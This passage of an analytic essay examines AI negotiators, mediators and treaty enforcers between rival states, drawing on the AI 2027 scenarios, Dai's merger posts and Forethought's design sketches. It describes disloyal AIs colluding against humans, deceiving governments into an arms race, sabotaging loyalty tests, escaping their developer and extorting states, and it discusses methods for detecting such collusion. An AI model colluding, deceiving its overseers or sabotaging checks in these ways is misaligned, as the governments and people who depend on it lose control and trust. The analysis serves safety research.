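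A clean audit also goes out of date. Patell and Guest observe that a state's intentions can change along with its leaders, so a government that was content with a neutral mediator may later try to corrupt it. Both states would have to repeat their checks after every update, and probably between updates.

### How much risk of a rigged mediator is acceptable?

No audit can reduce the risk to zero, so a government has to decide how much it will accept. Let G be what the state gains from an honest mediator, compared with direct talks, and L what it loses from a rigged one. If r is the probability that the mediator is rigged, the state gains on average when

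(1 − r) × G > r × L

which means that r must be below G/(G + L).

In the war example, the best mediator lowers the risk of war from 20% to 12.5%, and war destroys 30% of the field. G, the average gain for each state, is therefore 0.075 × 0.3 / 2, or about 0.011 of the field's original value. For L, suppose that a rigged mediator offers a weak state 0.3 when its rival is also weak and an honest mediator would have proposed half. The weak state would accept, believing its rival was strong, and lose 0.2. The limit is then 0.011/0.211, or about 5%.

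That limit depends on what the state knows about itself, on what would happen without the mediator and on how bad a betrayal could be:

| State and alternative to the mediator | G | Limit if L = 0.2 | Limit if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not yet know its strength; best direct talks | 0.011 | 5% | 1% |
| Knows it is weak; best direct talks | 0.0375 | 16% | 4% |
| Knows it is strong; best direct talks | −0.015 | Never use it | Never use it |
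| Does not yet know its strength; no communication | 0.056 | 22% | 5% |

These gains include only the avoided damage to the gas field. If the governments also counted deaths from a war, G would be larger and they could accept more risk. But a leak about submarines could do more harm than losing the entire field.

The formula also shows how good an audit needs to be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the mediator is rigged, and commissions an audit that would detect 75% of rigged mediators and never flag a sound one. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining risk is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, still slightly above the limit. A second audit of the same quality would reduce it to 1.5%, but only if it looked for different tricks. If both audits would miss the same tricks, the second would add almost nothing.

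The calculation so far leaves out the risk that a rival has corrupted the state's own negotiator. If that risk were 5%, with the same loss of 0.2, the acceptable risk for the shared mediator would rise from about 5% to 10%. A state that buys its AI abroad therefore has less reason to insist on a nearly perfect mediator than a state that builds its own.

It may be easier to reduce the possible loss, L, than to find every hidden loyalty. If A told the mediator only whether it was strong or weak, and kept its submarine positions and lowest acceptable offer secret, a rigged mediator would have less to give away. Requiring a minister to approve every proposal could also prevent some bad deals. If such limits cut L from 0.2 to 0.05, the acceptable risk would rise to about 18%.

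## Proposals in which states' own AIs create or use a neutral one

A government can test its own AI on its own hardware, but it has to inspect a shared mediator on hardware that its rival can also access. Some proposals would therefore have each state's own AI, which its government already has some reason to trust, help build a neutral system or deal with one on the state's behalf. Nobody has built such a system for rival states, and the most detailed accounts are fictional scenarios, which can show how a design might fail but not how likely it is to fail.

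### Merging instead of trading

The idea that AIs might build a common successor is almost twenty years old. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. They can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers may serve themselves instead of its owners.

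Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without that last drawback. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, then give it all their information and property. Each would only have to check the new AI while they are building it, whereas under a treaty between separate systems each has to watch the other for as long as the treaty lasts. Dai thought checking the new AI would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

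A successor might also help a state reveal private information. Suppose A has quiet submarines that B doesn't know about. A could get a larger share of the gas field by revealing them, but B might then learn how to find them. If the two are building a successor, they can first give it a rule that raises A's share if A proves it has the submarines. A can then reveal them without relying on B's promise of a larger share. But A still needs the successor to take over before B can use what it has learned.

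Dai also considered AIs that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. But he noted that this process might stall when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left. Two rival superpowers would have the same problem.

Choosing the successor's goal is also difficult. Today's language models have no explicit utility functions to average, so their makers would have to write down a compromise and train the new system to follow it. Even with clear goals, two rational AIs may agree to merge only into one that breaks the standard rules of rational choice, as Dai observed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). A shared AI might need an unusual rule, such as the shifting weights in Critch's analysis.

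Giving up control may be the hardest part for governments. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that an AI people can shut down or change seems unable to merge with one they can't. Each government wants to be able to correct its own negotiator, but B has no use for a successor that A can retrain. When the AIs merge, both governments would therefore have to give up the control that made them willing to rely on their own AIs.

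### Consensus-1 and the replacement of chips

The best-known version of a common successor appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they develop AI far more capable than people. In both of the story's endings, the American and Chinese AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them and enforces a treaty. *AI 2027* presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither.

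A separate explanation in the scenario describes how such a deal could work if both AIs were loyal. The two sides would design a new AI that always obeys the treaty, then replace their old systems with it. The authors think the first step is impossible today, but they expect it to become easy once researchers can reliably make very capable AIs follow written instructions, since a treaty could serve as those instructions. The second step is harder because each side must confirm that the other is really replacing its old systems.

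In one of the endings, factories start producing tamper-evident chips that can run only the treaty-abiding AI. Both countries install them over several months, pacing the work to finish at about the same time. They can replace the most important chips first, so that both soon have a lot to lose by cheating.

Suppose A breaks the deal when both sides have replaced 30% of their chips. A then has to fight all of B's systems and the 30% of its own that now enforce the treaty. If each state started with 100 units of computing power, and every unit counts equally in a fight, A has 70 units against 130. The table applies the same calculation to other stages and to a cheater that started with five times its rival's computing power, which is OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent at one point in the story.

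| Share of chips replaced | Equal states: cheater against the rest | Cheater with five times as much: cheater against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 450 against 150 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 |

Between equally strong states, cheating almost immediately becomes a fight the cheater would lose. A much stronger state keeps its advantage until it has replaced 40% of its chips, so its weaker partner depends on its good behaviour for longer.

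Either side could hide a data centre that runs the old AI. But once the new AI runs on most of a country's computers, it is bound to look for the hidden site and expose it. The authors think neither state then needs to trust the other.

These figures assume that the new chips can be used against a state that cheats. But A owns the buildings and the power supply, so it might switch its new chips off. At the 30% stage, it would then have 70 units against B's 100, which is a much smaller disadvantage. The relative pace of replacement also matters, because if A has replaced most of its chips and B has replaced none, A has limited its own ability to cheat while B is as free to cheat as it was at the start.

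If the method worked, it would solve much of the commitment problem, because a government's own computers would enforce the treaty even if the government changed its mind in five years. But the states would still need to trust the new AI. They would have to decide whether to trust it before the replacement had gone far, because each new chip would make Consensus-1 harder to stop if it was not what the governments thought it was.

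### When the negotiators make the deal for themselves

That is what goes wrong in the scenario's "race" ending. OpenBrain's Agent-5 secretly serves the goals of an earlier AI, and DeepCent-2 has goals of its own. The two have already agreed to support each other against people. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. An arms race follows, and the AIs propose Consensus-1 as a way to end it. The governments believe it will care about both nations, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. No rival is left to oppose it, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

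In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain instead shuts down its disloyal AI and builds a loyal one, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is still disloyal and secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Safer-4 bargains with it and reports everything to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. *AI 2027* describes that treaty as a decoy. Consensus-1 enforces both the public terms and the secret ones, and no later order or retraining can override them. China's government falls about two years later, after its own AI systems sabotage its response to protests.

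In a 2026 variation on the story, written with help from members of the same team, three AIs negotiate. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Agent-4 has escaped from OpenBrain and works for more than a dozen governments, and Deep-2 has great influence in China. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are disloyal and have access to drones and biological weapons. They offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 agrees to divide the rest of the universe with them. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the offer, and the other governments hear only about an arms control treaty.

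| Scenario | Loyal AIs | Who learns the real terms | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | None | No government | The successor serves the two AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One of two | The United States | Safer-4 gets most of space for the United States; DeepCent-2 gets the rest |
| The 2026 variation | One of three | The United States | Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% for the United States and its allies |

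The comparison suggests that a loyal negotiator protects its own state from being deceived about the deal, but does nothing for the other side's public. It also doesn't guarantee good terms. In the variation, the disloyal AIs extort more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid war more than they do. It cares about the people a war would kill and is more cautious about risking everything.

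The variation also shows that the wait for a successor could be painful. The AIs need almost a year to produce enough of the special chips. Meanwhile, the treaty requires countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Inspectors must also keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. If the deal collapsed during those months, the disloyal AIs would return to their plan to take over.

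The variation borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two stories are not independent support for the idea. The variation's author first tried an ending without a common successor and another in which the successor protected many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author did not know whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

The secret bargain may also be harder to reach than it looks in the stories. One criticism of *AI 2027* is that Agent-5 is so much stronger than its Chinese counterpart that it would have little reason to share power. Disloyal AIs would also face the same technical problem as governments, because they would need to be sure that the successor had the goals they agreed on. The AIs in the variation are fairly confident of this, but not certain.

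### How a government might catch its negotiator colluding

AI negotiators collude when they reach an understanding that benefits them at the expense of the states they represent. A government could record every message its AI sends and might still miss the collusion. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 may have made its offer through hints in its public writing that Safer-4 understood but people did not notice.

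The same ending describes a more promising check, in which OpenBrain's researchers isolate several earlier copies of a suspect AI and question each about its past work. At first, the copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict one another when the researchers ask detailed follow-up questions. A government could question separate copies of its negotiator about the talks in the same way. It could also give the negotiator's files to an older, simpler model and investigate any large differences between the two models' advice. These checks would work less well if the negotiator had prepared its answers in advance or if the older model shared its faults.

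A state would struggle to act on a rival's warning about its own AI. In the story, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. It does run American-designed tests on its own computers, using older Chinese models, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at the data centres, but to China this sounds like another trick. Rivals have the most reason to look for disloyalty in a state's AI, but the state is least likely to believe them. A third country that both sides trust might have more success.

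### An enforcer for states

A more general argument from 2026, which builds on Fearon's account of why states fight, is that AI could end the rivalry between great powers. The author argues that these powers lack an enforcer that can punish cheating and can also receive and check secrets safely. Courts and police do this within a country. The American states went further and created a federal government with power over themselves, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to bind them. An AI that controlled weapons and reliably followed fixed rules might serve as that enforcer.

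The argument has two conditions, which are that the states' AIs can build such an enforcer and that people trust those AIs. The author suggests three ways to meet the first condition. Each would make some kinds of cheating harder:

- *Joint training.* Both states' AIs would train the enforcer together, so each could see the data and every step. But a state might hide its sabotage in data that looks harmless.
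- *Mutual inspection.* Each state's AI would examine the numbers, or weights, that make up the other's. This could reveal a plan to cheat, but it could also show A how to manipulate or attack B's negotiator.
- *Joint custody.* The states could encrypt the enforcer's weights and each hold half of the key, so that neither could change or restart it alone. Either could still block it by withholding its half, and whoever runs the hardware might copy the weights while they are in use.

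The author admits that a state could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, that examining a model's weights does not show how it will behave, and that someone has to check every checking method. The author replies that states need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative. Hiding a large operation is difficult, AIs more capable than people could find better ways to inspect each other, and a government may accept some remaining risk if it fears war or defeat.

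This reply is sound, but it can justify uncomfortably high risks. As with the rigged mediator, a government gains on average if the risk of a rigged enforcer is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an honest one and L is the loss from a rigged one. Suppose an honest enforcer would let a state keep everything it values and a rigged one would leave it with nothing. A state that expects to keep half without a deal has G = L = 0.5 and should accept a risk of up to 50%. If it expects to keep only a tenth, it should accept up to 90%. The reply is therefore a better explanation of why desperate leaders might agree to an enforcer than an argument that the enforcer would be safe.

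The second condition, trust in the AIs, has a related weakness. The author expects leaders to trust the AIs that negotiate because those AIs will already be running much of the economy and the armed forces. The author also expects the AIs to explain to leaders why a deal is better than the alternative. But a disloyal AI that wanted a common successor could make the alternative look worse than it is. A government would need separate advice on how dangerous its position was, preferably from a source that had no part in designing the enforcer.

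A commenter objected that rising stakes could lead to war before anyone finishes a deal. If the winner of an AI race might control everything, a state that fears it is losing may attack while it can. The commenter asked for a missing comparison of how quickly AI improves cooperation and how quickly it increases the danger that one side takes everything. The author recognises that faster change makes promises harder to rely on, but thinks it also increases the pressure to negotiate. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The author also suggests that states could start with small agreements and expand them, gaining some experience with an enforcer before it controlled anything vital.

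Even an honest enforcer could preserve a bad settlement. The settlement would reflect the balance of power when the states signed it, and the author warns that AIs loyal to a few leaders could help them take everyone else's share permanently. For the gas field, a fixed rule is useful for stopping A from seizing the rest in five years, but much less useful if nobody can change it when the field runs dry or a new government wants different terms.

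Of the three techniques, only joint custody offers much protection after the enforcer is built, because it makes it harder for a later government acting alone to corrupt the enforcer. Joint custody does not help if the enforcer was already faulty when the states locked it away.

### A negotiator for each side and a mediator between them

A less drastic design leaves both states' AIs in place. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools that companies, communities and eventually governments might use to reach agreements. It is part of the organisation's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026).

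Each party has its own AI negotiator, which reads that party's documents and asks about anything important that remains unclear. The negotiators talk through a neutral mediator, which receives confidential positions from both sides, looks for deals that both would like and sends back proposals. Each negotiator then gives its party a proposal and explains why it would be difficult to get more.

Two other tools could help the parties keep the agreement. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what the agreement requires. Before it takes effect, the parties would confirm that the arbitrator understands the terms. A confidential monitor would examine one party's records, answer only the questions that both parties had agreed on and then delete the data. It would also report whether it had seen enough to answer them and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

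| Component | What it sees | What a state must trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Own negotiator | The state's files and its answers to questions | Serve the state's real interests and protect its secrets |
| Neutral mediator | Whatever each side confides | Keep those secrets and favour neither side |
| Arbitrator | The agreement and both sides' evidence | Judge conflicting evidence fairly |
| Confidential monitor | One state's relevant records | Notice missing or forged records and reveal only the agreed answers |

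In the gas field dispute, the monitor could read A's production records and tell B only whether A had kept to its share. This resembles an information barrier, but the monitor would need far more judgement. A might give it a complete set of false records from an imaginary gas company. Forethought therefore suggests building prototypes that try to distinguish a real environment from a counterfeit one. Arbitration would also be harder between states than in business, because the sketch allows appeals to human auditors and finally to the courts.

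A state with its own negotiator doesn't have to trust the mediator as much. A's negotiator can choose what to tell the mediator instead of handing over A's whole file. The negotiator can also study each proposal before A's ministers see it. If the mediator slips in a clause that lets its developer run the gas field for fifty years, a good negotiator should notice. The governments can reject any proposal and replace the mediator after a bad experience, which would be impossible with Consensus-1.

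But the negotiator can't detect every kind of bias. If a rigged mediator offers A 30% of the gas as though B were strong, A's negotiator can't detect this because it hasn't seen B's file. If the states used the same mediator for many small disputes, A could compare the mediator's offers with what later became known about B, but a single dispute over a gas field would give A no such record.

The mediator still receives secrets, so Forethought suggests transparent code and cryptographic protection when the stakes are high. These would remove the need to trust a company or a foreign official. But each government would instead have to trust how the system was built, including its code, hardware and model training, before confiding anything. Forethought says that current systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably serve a person's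 deeper interests rather than simply please them.

Lying also remains a problem. Forethought accepts that, as the impossibility theorems imply, misleading the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile. It hopes for rules that make such opportunities rare, hard to identify or not very valuable. In online discussion of the sketches, someone suggested that the theorems assume perfectly rational parties, and that real ones might be unable to work out when to lie. This would help little if their AI negotiators could work it out for them. Repeated dealings might help more, because a state caught in a lie would lose credibility in later talks.

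Tools that make cooperation easier also make collusion easier. Forethought warns that companies could use them to fix prices and small groups could use them to plan coups, and that confidential versions are particularly risky. Two governments could likewise use a secret channel to divide a third country's waters. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, which would at least give governments time to see how the tools fail in lower-stakes disputes.

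### When both negotiators have the same blind spot

How much protection a second loyal negotiator adds against a faulty mediator depends on whether the two negotiators make the same mistakes. Either could object to a clause that harms both states, such as the fifty-year contract. Suppose each would miss 10% of such clauses. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same clause only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the two governments bought the same base model, both negotiators could miss the same 10% of clauses, and the second would add nothing.

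Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. If each negotiator misses a share m of the clauses and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both miss one is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured such correlations on 50 forecasting questions with four families of models. The average was 0.68 for agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running different ones. With m at 10%, these figures give:

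| Relationship between the two negotiators | Correlation | Harmful clauses that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 1% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Same model | 0.68 | 7.1% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 10% |

A bias towards B is worse for A, because B's negotiator has no reason to complain about it. A's only protection is its own negotiator, which will miss the bias if it shares the flaw that made the division look fair to the mediator. Suppose the mediator produces an unfair proposal 10% of the time and A's negotiator would overlook unfairness in 10% of cases. If these failures are independent, 1% of all proposals are both unfair and unnoticed. If their correlation is 0.68, the figure is 7.1%, so A's negotiator overlooks 71% of the mediator's unfair proposals.

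Buying AIs from different companies helps, but less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation probably comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which would make even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and surprising events alone cannot account for that. The models learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar training methods.

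Programming is a closer comparison, because the tests have right answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five versions of a program, each written by a different model, improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so better negotiators might not be better checks on each other.

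A weaker state's AI negotiator could share a flaw with its rival's without the state knowing. Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses may pass from the larger model to every model trained this way. A government that bought a cheap negotiator would therefore need to know which model it was distilled from, and whether the mediator came from the same one.

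None of these studies involved treaties, so the figures in the table are only illustrations. A state could test its own protection by planting harmful clauses in practice agreements and seeing which ones its negotiator, the mediator and some unrelated models all missed. Depending on the results, it might have to choose between evening out the two sides' bargaining skill and reducing the risk that both overlook the same clause. Using copies of the same model can even out bargaining skill, as it did for some models in the grocery talks, but it makes shared oversights more likely.
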